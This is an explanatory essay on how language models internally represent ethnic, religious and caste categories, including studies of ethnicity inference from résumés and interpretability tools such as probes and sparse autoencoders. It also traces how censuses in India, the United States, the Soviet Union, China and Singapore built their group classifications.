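# Religious, Regional and Ethnic Categories Inside Language Models, and Who May Edit Them

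## How a language model represents a social group

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, form internal representations of religions, regions, castes, races and ethnic groups. These representations are patterns in the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. The model develops them while learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text; developers do not enter them by hand. Researchers can now locate some of these patterns and weaken, remove or amplify them, often to stop a model from treating people differently by race or religion. Each such edit depends on an answer to the much older question of which groups exist and who belongs to them.

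### A résumé that mentions Tamil

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much language models could infer about job applicants in Singapore from anonymised résumés. They generated 100 résumés without names for real local job advertisements, then added lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that pointed to one of four ethnicities. The language line for an "Indian" candidate might read "English, Tamil, Hindi". The models then chose between Chinese, Malay, Indian, Caucasian and Unsure. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 on macro-F1, where a perfect score is 1. Its score barely changed when the researchers removed hobbies, volunteering and activities, but fell to 0.130 when they also removed the language line.

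Tan and colleagues took the word "Indian" from Singapore's census and gave it to the model as an option in the prompt. The census also designates Tamil as that category's mother tongue. "Indian" is here an official category, meaning one that a state fixes for a census, register, identity document or law.

A résumé's language line is enough for a model to guess the applicant's background, but a model can also guess without that clue. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the language and varied only in the prose about community work and interests. The models they tested still recovered the intended background at an average rate of 0.757. With explicit cues the rate was 1.000 for every model, and with the faintest cues it ranged from 0.086 to 0.690.

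It is less clear whether the guess then affects hiring. In their Singapore study, Tan and colleagues found that résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Indian and Malay markers lowest. Chen and Xiao found differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point suitability scale between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts. They found a large gap when a model had to pick one of two résumés, but it disappeared when the model could declare a tie. The lack of a tie option cannot explain the Singapore result, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties from the start. The two studies also differ in country, groups and models.

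Both examined only the models' answers. But a model computes its answer from its internal numbers. If two résumés differ in one line and the answer changes from "Unsure" to "Indian", those numbers must have changed in a way associated with "Indian".

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. This list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and open.

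The 768 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as a person's presumed ethnicity. The simplest way to find one is subtraction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran models on prompts about people of different races and genders, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference:

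direction = average activation for group A − average activation for group B

They also rescaled each coordinate by how much it normally varies. A new activation's position along the resulting line is a single number, higher when the text resembles group A's and lower when it resembles group B's. The race direction evidently covers inferred race as well as stated race, because editing along it also reduced bias when a résumé's only cue to race was an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions.

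A probe learns its directions from labelled examples. It is a simple classifier with one set of weights per label. For a label c and an activation x it computes

score(c) = w_c · x + b_c

where the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b_c is a constant. The label with the highest score wins. Each list of weights w_c is itself a direction, the one along which text looks more and more like label c.

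In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on sentences from American hospital notes to predict "White", "Black or African American" or "Asian". Some sentences never named a race and mentioned only a language or country of origin, for instance that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. The probes matched the annotators' label for these sentences 76 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model.

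A probe can return only the labels its makers gave it, and those labels depend on the classification scheme. An applicant recorded as "Indian" under a Singaporean scheme would be "Asian" under an American one. The hospital data set had two more categories, which Hu and colleagues dropped because one had three patients and the other had none. A label also doesn't establish what the probe has found. The words closest to their "White" direction from the indirect cues were Russian, Moscow and Kremlin, because Russian was the most frequent language among the white patients in those notes. In Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the units that lined up with "Asian" was most closely associated with the words Indian, India, Bollywood and Mumbai.

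### Features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations alone, whereas subtraction and probes start with groups that a researcher has already named. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature is a direction that researchers treat as standing for one concept. The method rests on two assumptions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions. The second is that the model uses slightly overlapping directions to represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation.

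An SAE works in two steps. Encoding turns the activation x into a strength for every feature on the list:

strength of feature i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned list of weights and b_i a learned constant. The "max" sets every negative result to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Decoding then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features that are on, each in proportion to its strength:

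rebuilt x = constant + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce both the total strength of the active features and the gap between x and its rebuilt version. These goals conflict. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a heavier penalty on strength leaves fewer features active, which makes the rebuilt version easier to interpret but loses more of the original information.

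*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes SAEs that turn GPT-2 Small's 768 numbers into about 25,000 possible features. About 65 of these are on for an average token at the eighth layer. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 on at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Their SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained.

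A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without being given a list of ethnic groups. Its makers choose the training text, the number of features and the sparsity penalty, and different choices can produce different features.

### A feature page and its label

An SAE does not name the features it finds, so the names must come from another source. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, shows the following for one feature of GPT-2 Small.

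| Part of the page | Content |
|---|---|
| First label | "characteristics related to social identity such as race, ethnicity, nationality, and religion" |
| Second label | "terms and references related to identity categories such as race, ethnicity, and nationality" |
| The ten tokens it makes most likely, with scores | four forms of "ethnic" or "ethnicity" (the highest at 1.61), four forms of "gender" (the highest at 1.42), "nationality" (1.48) and "socioeconomic" (1.14) |
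| Tokens it makes least likely | fragments with no obvious theme, such as "sers" and "ruck" |
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.131 percent |

Another language model wrote the labels. According to Shu and colleagues, the evidence for such a label commonly comes from the passages on which the feature is most active or from the words it makes more likely. A labelling model summarises this kind of evidence in a phrase. Neuronpedia credits gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the label for a second GPT-2 feature, which concerns "specific demographic groups".

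The labels in the table fit the feature only loosely. The ten tokens it promotes most include "socioeconomic" and several forms of "gender", which neither label mentions, but not "race" or "religion". A developer who switched this feature off to stop a model from taking race and religion into account might change how it writes about women and the poor.

The same feature can also get different labels. For one feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia shows a label from gpt-4o-mini about racial or ethnic groups in a political or historical context, and another from Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite that reads "social or political groups". For a feature of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia shows two labels from the same model, gemini-2.0-flash. One combines Indic religious terms, Indian names and Indian cinema, and the other is "Indic languages/documents".

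Labels matter because people use them to decide what to edit. One kind of edit is steering, which means adding a feature or direction to the model's activations, at a chosen strength, to change what it writes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for expertise changed models' hiring decisions on 111 résumés whose names signalled race and gender.

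Erasure changes a model's activations so that a property can no longer be read from them along chosen directions. Karvonen and Marks used a close variant of it to cut racial and gender gaps in interview rates from as much as 12 percent to below 2.5 percent.

### Three meanings of "category"

"Category" here can mean a group in society, an entry in a classification scheme, or a pattern in a model's activations. Tamils are a group in society. They share a language, have family ties and institutions, and argue among themselves about who counts as Tamil. The group would exist even if no census had ever listed it.

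"Indian" in Singapore's census is an entry in a classification scheme, a list of categories with rules for placing people in them. Under these rules, people may state their own category or none, which is self-identification, or someone else may place them in one, which is ascription. A model that infers "Indian" from a line about Tamil is ascribing, and it will do so with almost any list of categories. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had models sort people by American racial categories, Lebanese religious sect and Indian caste. Accuracy was 84.7 percent against the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported for themselves, 64.3 percent for sect and 74.0 percent for caste in land records. These results show that the records carry information about all three schemes, but not that the model organises people by any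 of them when nobody supplies a list.

A single feature can combine parts of several social groups and categories that classification schemes keep separate. Another GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia has a label about Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It is most active on "Lanka" and "Tamil", at strengths of up to about 28, and reaches about 15 on "Chennai", 9 on "Kerala" and between 6 and 7 on "Tibetan". It also reaches 19 on the first syllable of Lankford, the surname of a senator from Oklahoma. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into very weak activations, so the Tibetan examples may mean little, but the activation on Lankford is stronger than the one on Chennai. No census has a category that groups a country, a language and an Indian state with a surname that happens to resemble "Lanka". The feature presumably combines them because doing so helped to reconstruct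 the activations. Neuronpedia shows that a different feature makes the words Jewish, Hindu, Arab, Catholic and Muslim all more likely, so it combines religious and ethnic categories that many censuses separate.

### Contested categories

Some categories are contested, meaning that the people others place in them reject or argue over the category's existence, boundary, name or membership.

Ahmadis regard themselves as Muslims, but Pakistan's constitution has classed them as non-Muslims since 1974. Anyone who trains a probe for "Muslim" has to label texts about Ahmadis as Muslim or non-Muslim, or leave them out.

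For a regional example, Tamil nationalists in Sri Lanka claim the north and east of the island as a Tamil homeland. Many Tamil-speaking Muslims in the east, who consider themselves a separate people, reject that description of where they live.

The ethnic example is the "Indian" category in the résumés. In Singapore, this category also includes families from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, and a Sri Lankan Tamil might well reject the label. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their Tamil and Hindu markers do not capture the diversity of the country's South Asian communities, and they ask readers to treat the biases they measured as responses to Tamil markers specifically. They also have doubts about "Caucasian", a term from outdated racial classification that they kept only for consistency across their experiments.

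Suppose a developer finds a feature labeled "Indian" and wants to edit it. Does the category come from the training text, from a state and its census, or from the researchers who looked for the feature? What would the edit impose on the people the label describes, including those who dispute the label? Should the developer, a government, the user, or the people described decide whether to make the edit?

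## How states drew up their lists of groups

The category "Indian" that Tan and colleagues offered their models goes back to a British colonial census of 1891, and the category "Asian" in Hu and colleagues' hospital notes goes back to a 1997 revision of an American statistical directive. Officials created both for administrative purposes and left records of how they did it. Historians can often establish who wrote such lists, what answers the writers were working from, what rule they used to turn an answer into a category, and how the government intended to use the results.

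### Caste in India

A caste is a hereditary group whose members traditionally marry one another and often share an occupation. India has thousands of them. The British administration recorded caste in its censuses from 1872 to 1931. Enumerators wrote down the caste name each household gave, and provincial offices then merged spellings, regional names and occupational titles into tables. Chandramouli, who ran India's 2011 census, writes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* (2026) that officials regarded caste as a key to governing the country and often turned fluid identities into rigid categories.

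The 1891 census grouped castes by traditional occupation. Herbert Risley, the commissioner for 1901, told provincial officials to rank them instead by "social precedence as recognised by native public opinion". The officials consulted local notables, many of them from high castes, so a family's place in the table depended on what other people, especially those who ranked higher, thought of it. They asked, for example, whether a Brahman would accept water from a member of the caste. Risley also believed that rank followed race, and used nose measurements to argue that castes with broader noses ranked lower.

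Castes objected at once to how they were ranked. When officials proposed to class the Khatris of northern India with the Vaishyas, the merchant order of the Sanskrit texts, Khatris held a protest meeting in Bareilly, and Risley moved them up to the warrior order, the Kshatriyas. His successor dropped the ranking for the 1911 census, but castes continued to petition. L. S. S. O'Malley, who ran that census in Bengal, reported that the petitions he received weighed one and a half maunds, or about 55 kilograms. Many Bengalis asked for new caste names and higher positions because they believed the census was meant to fix each caste's status. This is an early case of what the philosopher Ian Hacking later called a looping effect, in which people change in response to how they are classified.

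Independent India stopped counting most castes. From 1951, its census recorded only the Scheduled Castes, mostly groups that higher castes had treated as untouchable, and the Scheduled Tribes. The law lists the groups in both categories. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can hold Scheduled Caste status, so someone who converts to Christianity loses it, even if neighbours treat the convert's family as they did before.

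Another category, Other Backward Classes (OBC), gives access to reserved places in public jobs and education. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India’s Census 2027*, explains that this is an administrative class, not a caste name. The central government and the states keep separate lists of OBC communities, and the lists do not fully match. Estimates of the category's size are still based on the 1931 census.

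In 2011 the government tried to get newer figures through a separate survey in which people could state any caste. Chandramouli recalls several hundred thousand different entries, including spelling variants, surnames, clans, sects and occupations. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, gave a much higher figure of over 4 million castes and sub-castes in *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026). The government told India's Supreme Court in 2021 that the 1931 census had listed 4,147.

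The thousandfold increase in caste entries between 1931 and 2011 came from how variants were handled rather than from new castes. Clerks merged the variants in 1931, but nobody had decided before the 2011 survey how to merge them. Chandramouli's description of the entries therefore seems more accurate than Sen's phrase "castes and sub-castes". The government published the survey's economic results but never its caste results.

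### The caste question in Census 2027

On 14 August 2026 the Indian government officially published 40 questions for its next census. *Is Caste Census Only In Name?* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that Question 10, which in 2011 covered only Scheduled Castes and Tribes, now reads "SC/ST/Caste". This makes Census 2027 the first since 1931 to record caste across the whole population. People outside the two scheduled groups state their caste or sub-caste, and the enumerator writes down the answer as given.

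The opposition Congress party had expected a prepared list for each state, like those in recent caste surveys in Bihar and Telangana. Jairam Ramesh, one of its general secretaries, called the method "deliberately flawed". Sen objected on statistical grounds and proposed a single question with four answers: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, OBC and Others. Baudh (2026) argues in *Census 2027 will count caste* that OBCs and the "General" population (those outside the reserved groups) will stay invisible in the data, although the government revived the caste count to make them visible.

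The proposed list for each state would count castes, but its makers would decide in advance which caste names to include. Sen's four answers would be easy to tabulate, but they would count legal classes, so two castes that share only their legal position would be counted as one. Respondents would also have to know whether the central or the state list applied to them. The open question lets people use their own name for themselves, but somebody must group the answers before they are usable. Chandramouli wants officials to finalise and test the rules for coding, transliteration and ambiguous entries before they start counting.

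Residents of Ladakh and the snow-bound parts of Jammu and Kashmir could fill in the 2027 census form online from 17 August 2026, and enumerators went door to door in September, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027* (2026). A census official said in Kashmir Life's *Census 2027* that enumerators had finished there by 6 October, after covering 5,292 enumeration blocks. Most of India will answer the census between 25 January and 28 February 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Population census begins Jan 25, barring snow-bound regions* (2026).

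### Race in the United States

American officials have recorded race in some form in every census since 1790. For most of that time the enumerator decided, usually by looking. In 1890 Congress wanted to know how far Black and white Americans had mixed, and the Census Office told enumerators to sort people by fractions of "black blood":

| Category in 1890 | Share of "black blood" |
|---|---|
| Black | three-fourths or more |
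| Mulatto | three-eighths to five-eighths |
| Quadroon | one-fourth |
| Octoroon | one-eighth, or any trace |

The scale has gaps. For example, someone with eleven-sixteenths black ancestry falls between "mulatto" and "black". This hardly mattered in practice, because enumerators had no ancestry records to check. The Census Office later dismissed the results as of little value.

By 1930 census officials had stopped recording fractions of African ancestry. Public Books' *Understanding Race with AI* says the 1930 census solidified the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black. The same census added "Mexican" as a race, for people who were born in Mexico, or had parents born there, and who were not "definitely" white, Black, Indian, Chinese or Japanese. Enumerators counted about 1.4 million people in this category. Mexican American organisations and the Mexican government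 protested, partly because whiteness was still a condition for naturalisation. In 1940 the Census Bureau told enumerators to record Mexicans as white unless they clearly belonged to another race.

Today's American categories originated in Directive 15 of 1977. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets statistical policy for the federal government, wrote it with other agencies, largely because they needed comparable figures to enforce the new civil rights laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. "Hispanic origin" was a separate ethnic category. For people of mixed ancestry, agencies were to use the category that best matched "the individual's recognition in his community". This still classified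 people by how others saw them, but it relied on their community's view instead of the enumerator's observation.

By then most Americans were filling in their own census forms. In 1997 OMB made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation was more practical. It also put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories and let people choose more than one race, which they first did in the 2000 census.

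The new list fitted two groups badly. Agencies counted people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin as White, whether or not they identified as White. Many Hispanics did not see themselves in any of the races. In the 2020 census, 43.5 percent of Hispanics either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race", the category for people who fit none of the named groups. OMB took the growth of such responses as a main sign that its list no longer matched how people identified.

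The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) made "Hispanic or Latino" one of the options in a combined race and ethnicity question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. Staff from 35 agencies prepared the change. They relied on a 2015 test with 1.2 million housing units and about 75,000 follow-up interviews, and on more than 20,000 public comments. The notice describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs, not as an attempt to define race biologically.

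Some commenters feared that a combined race and ethnicity question would lead Afro-Latinos to tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The 2015 test found no significant fall in the number of Afro-Latinos. But in interviews with fewer people, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only that box, though they had chosen both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black" when researchers recruited them. OMB adopted the combined question and asked for more research.

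Other commenters, who were organised advocates, wanted the MENA category to name Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. OMB declined because most people from those groups had not selected MENA in the test.

### Where the American revision stands

The 2024 standards are still formally in force, but the Census Bureau is not using them in its largest annual survey and may never use them in a census. The first delay came in September 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget (2025) said that the standards "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time to submit their plans and moved the final deadline from March to September 2029. In December, the official Mark Calabria publicly confirmed for the first time that the Trump administration might not use the new categories (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) postponed the deadline for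 agencies' plans by another year, to March 2027.

In May, the Census Bureau went further and announced that it would keep the 1997 standards in the 2027 American Community Survey, where it had intended to introduce the new question (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). Middle Eastern people therefore still count as White. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's director, Russell Vought, has attacked the 2024 standards as more elaborate machinery for sorting citizens by race, and argues that finer categories produce more grievances. Supporters reply that nobody can find a disparity without the categories. One cited data showing that fewer Black and Latino people received food aid than their eligibility would predict.

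In September the Census Bureau (2026) proposed to restrict demographic questions in the census and stop asking about race and ethnicity in 2030, on the ground that a count for dividing seats among the states "should be colorblind". The bureau could still collect race data through other surveys and government records. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that the bureau has not said whether such records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the United States would go back to assigning people's race for them after some sixty years of self-reporting, this time using a database instead of enumerators.

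Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments by the deadline of 2 November. An outside analysis of about 52,000 earlier comments found that 86 percent opposed the proposal, although people who write to a government docket are not a representative sample of the public. The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later.

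### Nationalities in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet and Chinese governments also received more group names than they could use, and they assigned ethnographers to the problem. The Russian Empire's 1897 census had asked about language and religion but not nationality. The Soviet government needed to know people's nationality because it was dividing the country into national republics and districts with their own schools and officials.

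In *Empire of Nations* (2005), the historian Francine Hirsch describes how the 1926 Soviet census recorded nationality. Ethnographers drew up an official list of 172 nationalities and a dictionary that matched other names to the entries on it. Enumerators had to accept the nationality a person claimed, but if the person answered with a religion, a clan or a place, they had to ask again. Clerks then used the dictionary to assign each answer to an official nationality, which the person could not choose.

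By the 1939 census, the list of major nationalities had fewer than 60 entries. Joseph Stalin had said in 1936 that the country had about 60. Officials shortened the list by merging small groups into larger ones. For example, they counted Mingrelians and Svans, who had been separate groups in the 1926 census, as Georgians. Hirsch connects the mergers to Soviet ethnographers' expectation that development under socialism would fuse clans and small peoples into modern nations. The shorter list recorded this result before it had happened.

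The Soviet state also moved away from self-identification. When it began recording nationality in internal passports in 1932, it used what the holder declared, but from 1938 officials took it from the parents' documents.

The People's Republic of China also began by letting people name themselves. In its first census, in 1953 and 1954, people gave more than 400 names for their nationalities, over 200 of them in the south-western province of Yunnan. Some names were given by only one person. The government had promised every minority at least one seat in the National People's Congress, so it had to settle on a fixed number of nationalities.

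Thomas Mullaney's *Coming to Terms with the Nation* (2011) describes how a team of ethnologists, linguists and party officials went to Yunnan in 1954 and reduced the province's list of ethnic names to about two dozen in roughly six months. They had no time for long fieldwork, so they began with language. They used a scheme derived from a classification of Yunnan's languages by Henry Davies, a British army officer who had travelled there in the 1890s. Groups with related languages became candidates for a merger. The team then considered whether these groups could come to see themselves as one nationality, which Mullaney calls their "ethnic potential", and met local representatives to persuade them to accept the merger. The state could therefore recognise a nationality before its members felt that they belonged together.

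China recognises 56 nationalities, including the Han majority. It added the last one, the Jino, in 1979, but the 2010 census still listed about 640,000 people as "not yet identified". Much depended on the local office. The Mosuo live around a lake on the border between Yunnan and Sichuan, and officials count them as Naxi in Yunnan and as Mongols in Sichuan.

### Singapore's four races

In 1881 British officials in the Straits Settlements, the colony that included Singapore, published an alphabetical list of dozens of "nationalities". Ten years later they grouped these under a few headings, including "Chinese", "Malays and other Natives of the Archipelago" and "Tamils and other Natives of India". Later officials shortened the last of these headings to "Indians". The census answers did not require this grouping. In a 1987 study of census classifications in Malaysia, the sociologist Charles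 Hirschman links it to the growth of European racial thinking.

Independent Singapore kept the categories Chinese, Malay, Indian and Other, or CMIO. Each combines groups that were once listed separately. "Chinese" includes speakers of Hokkien, Teochew and Cantonese, "Malay" includes people of Javanese, Boyanese and Bugis descent, and "Other" includes Eurasians, Arabs and Japanese. In the 2020 census, residents were 74.3 percent Chinese, 13.5 percent Malay, 9.0 percent Indian and 3.2 percent Other.

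Parents register a child's race at birth, and it later appears on the child's identity card. For decades, the child of a mixed marriage normally took the father's race. Since 2011 parents can register a double race such as "Indian-Chinese", but the government uses only the first part for ethnic quotas in public housing. Race also guides which second language a child studies at school, which helps to explain why the list is so short. Each of the three named races is tied to one main language (Mandarin, Malay or Tamil), whether or not the child's family ever spoke it. A census heading linked Tamil to "Indian" long before Tan and colleagues used a line about Tamil to signal that an applicant was Indian.

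### "Hindu" and the world religions

"Hindu" was originally a Persian geographical term for the people living around and beyond the river Indus. "Hinduism", as the name of one religion comparable to Christianity, became common in English only in the early nineteenth century. Colonial census officials then had to decide who belonged to it, and in practice they used "Hindu" for Indians who were not Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Jain, Buddhist, Parsi or "animist", the officials' word for followers of tribal peoples' religions.

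The 1911 commissioner, E. A. Gait, tried to find out what these people had in common. He asked provincial officials which castes failed any of ten tests, such as accepting the authority of the Vedas, having access to temples and not eating beef. In the Central Provinces and Berar, about a quarter of the people recorded as Hindus rejected the supremacy of the Brahmans and the authority of the Vedas, a third could not enter temples, and two-fifths ate beef. Gait still counted them as Hindus, but his inquiry alarmed Hindu politicians because the British had recently given Muslims separate seats in legislatures and the size of each religion had become a political issue.

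Some communities answered with two religions. In Gujarat, several groups combined Hindu and Muslim practices, and the superintendent for Bombay entered them as "Hindu-Muhammadans". Gait thought the superintendent should have put each group under one religion or the other.

Indian law still defines Hindus partly by exclusion. The Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 applies to Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, and in general to anyone else living in the country who is not a Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jew. In the 2011 census, about 5 million people wrote in Sarna, a religion of tribal communities in eastern India centred on sacred groves. The form had no separate box for Sarna, so they appear in the main tables under "Other religions and persuasions". American censuses from 1920 to 1940 listed "Hindu" as a race, which included Sikhs and Muslims from India.

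European scholars made the wider list of "world religions" that textbooks now use. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of ideas, traces its history in *The Invention of World Religions* (2005). Until the early nineteenth century, European writers commonly divided humanity into Christians, Jews, Muslims and everyone else, whom they called pagans, heathens or idolaters. By the early twentieth century, they had replaced the last category with a list of Buddhism, Hinduism, Confucianism, Taoism, Shinto, Zoroastrianism and a few more.

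The scholars built this list largely from texts. Philologists had learned Sanskrit, Pali and Avestan, and they looked for a religion behind each body of scripture. The *Sacred Books of the East*, a 50-volume series that the Oxford scholar Max Müller began publishing in 1879, is a major example of this approach. Masuzawa argues that the new list looked pluralist but kept European assumptions about what a religion must have, such as a founder or a canon, and about which peoples were capable of a universal one. Some of the scholars classed Islam as the national religion of the Arabs, although most Muslims were not Arabs.

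The method had no good category for people without scriptures. The religions of Africa, Oceania, Siberia and the Americas remained a single category under successive names such as "primitive", "tribal" and "traditional", although a Yoruba diviner and a Siberian shaman have less in common than a Jew and a Muslim. The method was little better at classifying people who combined traditions. A Chinese family might visit a Buddhist temple, honour its ancestors and hire a Taoist priest for a funeral without belonging to any of the three religions on the list.

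### Five choices in every scheme

Anyone who writes a list of groups must decide how many to include, whether a person can belong to more than one, what happens to people who fit none, who assigns people to groups, and who may change the list. Four schemes in use at the end of 2026 differ on these points.

| Scheme | How fine | More than one group? | Residual category | Who assigns | Who revises |
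|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Census 2027 | open answers, plus lists of Scheduled Castes and Tribes | one caste answer | depends on later coding | respondents, then coders | the government; Parliament for the scheduled lists |
| United States, 1997 standards | five races, with Hispanic origin separate | yes | "Some Other Race" in the census | respondents, or observers where more practical | OMB |
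| China | 56 nationalities | no | "not yet identified" | the state, from the parents' nationality | the central government |
| Singapore | four races | double races, but the first part counts for quotas | "Other" | parents, under state rules | the government |

The right number of groups depends on what the list is for. China wanted few enough nationalities to seat in a congress, and Singapore wanted few enough languages to teach. Neither purpose favours using the groups that people would name for themselves. In 2024 American officials told agencies to collect detailed answers by default and also report them under broad headings. They allowed exemptions because detailed questions take respondents longer to answer, and the answers can make members of a small group identifiable.

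A rule about multiple answers can change a group's counted size even when people's identities stay the same. The number of Americans counted under two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9 percent) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2 percent) in 2020. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing.

A residual category can have a name other than "Other". Colonial officials used "Hindu" as one, and American agencies use "White" in a similar way for Lebanese and Iranians. When a category is explicitly labeled "Other", its growth is a sign that the list may be missing a group, as it was with Hispanics. Schemes with no "Other", such as the three labels in Hu and colleagues' probes, lack this sign.

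The count also depends on who assigns the label. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives two estimates of the number of people of MENA origin in the United States in 2024. Based only on self-reported ancestry, there were 3.1 million. Adding race, birthplace, language and family relationships raises the figure to 5.2 million. The wider rule includes people whom the ancestry question misses, and it also labels people who did not choose that label when asked. A language model that infers ethnicity from the languages listed on a résumé uses the same kind of evidence as the wider rule.

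Revising a list can take decades, or it can be done with a single notice. American agencies spent about ten years on the research behind the 2024 categories, and the Census Bureau withdrew them from its main survey in a supplement to a federal listing. In India only Parliament can add a caste to the Scheduled Castes or remove one. Revisions don't change what people have already written, however. The American census reports of 1930 still list Mexicans and Hindus as races, and a model trained on old documents learns from the old lists as well as the new ones.

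## What official categories do to the people classified

When Bengalis petitioned the 1911 census for new caste names, the census's list of castes had already influenced what they wanted. Philosophers and social scientists have described this process in several ways, and they disagree about how much a category can change people by itself and how much must already exist before officials write anything down.

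### Making up people

In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) calls classified people "moving targets". In what he calls the looping effect, people change in response to a classification, and the experts who study them then have to revise their description. Sometimes a classification also produces a kind of person who did not exist before, which Hacking calls "making up people".

Hacking's simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. Their early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, because therapists had come to expect more and drew them out. Hacking claims that in 1955 multiple personality was "not a way to be a person", meaning that people did not understand themselves as multiples or deal with their families and employers that way. This claim does not depend on whether anyone had the disorder in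 1955, so someone who thinks the diagnosis was always spurious can accept it.

Hacking attributes this effect not to a name alone but to five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people classified, the institutions that deal with them, beliefs about them, and the experts. He once treated "interactive kinds" as a special class of categories, but had dropped that idea by 2006 because no clear line separates them from other categories. Each case therefore needs its own history. *Making Up People*, his essay in the London Review of Books, adds resistance to these influences. Gay people, for example, took back control of a category that doctors had defined.

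Most of these examples come from medicine, where patients and experts meet repeatedly. A census official may visit only once in ten years, so official categories might not loop in the same way.

### Simplification and lives that do not fit

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott explains that governments replace local practices with uniform ones because they cannot tax, conscript or police people they cannot identify. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered families without fixed surnames to take them from a printed catalogue. Officials gave different pages to different towns, and in some places nearly everyone got a surname beginning with the same letter. Their descendants still have these names. Scott does not think such simplification is always harmful. The disasters in the book also involve a grand plan to remake society,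 a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) use the word "torque" for the twisting of a person's life when a formal category conflicts with their history, family or appearance. They also distinguish classifying people by exact conditions for membership from classifying them by resemblance to a typical member. Officials often claim to do the first while doing the second, which lets them choose whichever suits them. In South Africa, the staff of one hospital could not tell whether an unconscious woman belonged in the European or the coloured ward, so they put her in a side ward by herself.

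### What makes a social category real

If people made a category, it can seem to follow that the category is unreal. The philosopher Sally Haslanger rejects this inference. In "Gender and Race" (2000), Haslanger proposes that a group is racialised in a given society when three things hold:

- Others take its members' bodies, as they see or imagine them, as evidence of ancestry in a certain region.
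- Prevailing ideas treat this as a reason for the members to hold a higher or lower social position.
- Being marked in this way helps to keep them in that position.

On this definition, races are real because the hierarchy is real, even though they are not biological divisions. If the hierarchy ended, the groups in it would stop being races, though their members could still share a language or a religion.

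The philosopher Ásta gives a different account in *Categories We Live By* (2018), starting with an example from baseball. An umpire tries to judge where the ball went, but the pitch counts as a strike because the umpire calls it one, even if the call is mistaken. Similarly, people with authority or social standing try to track an underlying trait such as ancestry, and in doing so confer a status on someone that permits some actions and blocks others. One person can therefore have one race at a government office and another among neighbours, whereas race on Haslanger's definition depends on the hierarchy of the whole society.

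The sociologist Rogers Brubaker, in *Ethnicity without groups*, warns against a different mistake, "groupism", which he defines as treating ethnic groups, nations and races as bounded, uniform things that can have interests and act. Members of a group in the full sense deal with one another, feel solidarity and can act together, while a category is only a possible basis for such a group. Confusing the two is reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Scholars reify by accident, but political leaders do it deliberately, and when they succeed, a united group can briefly exist.

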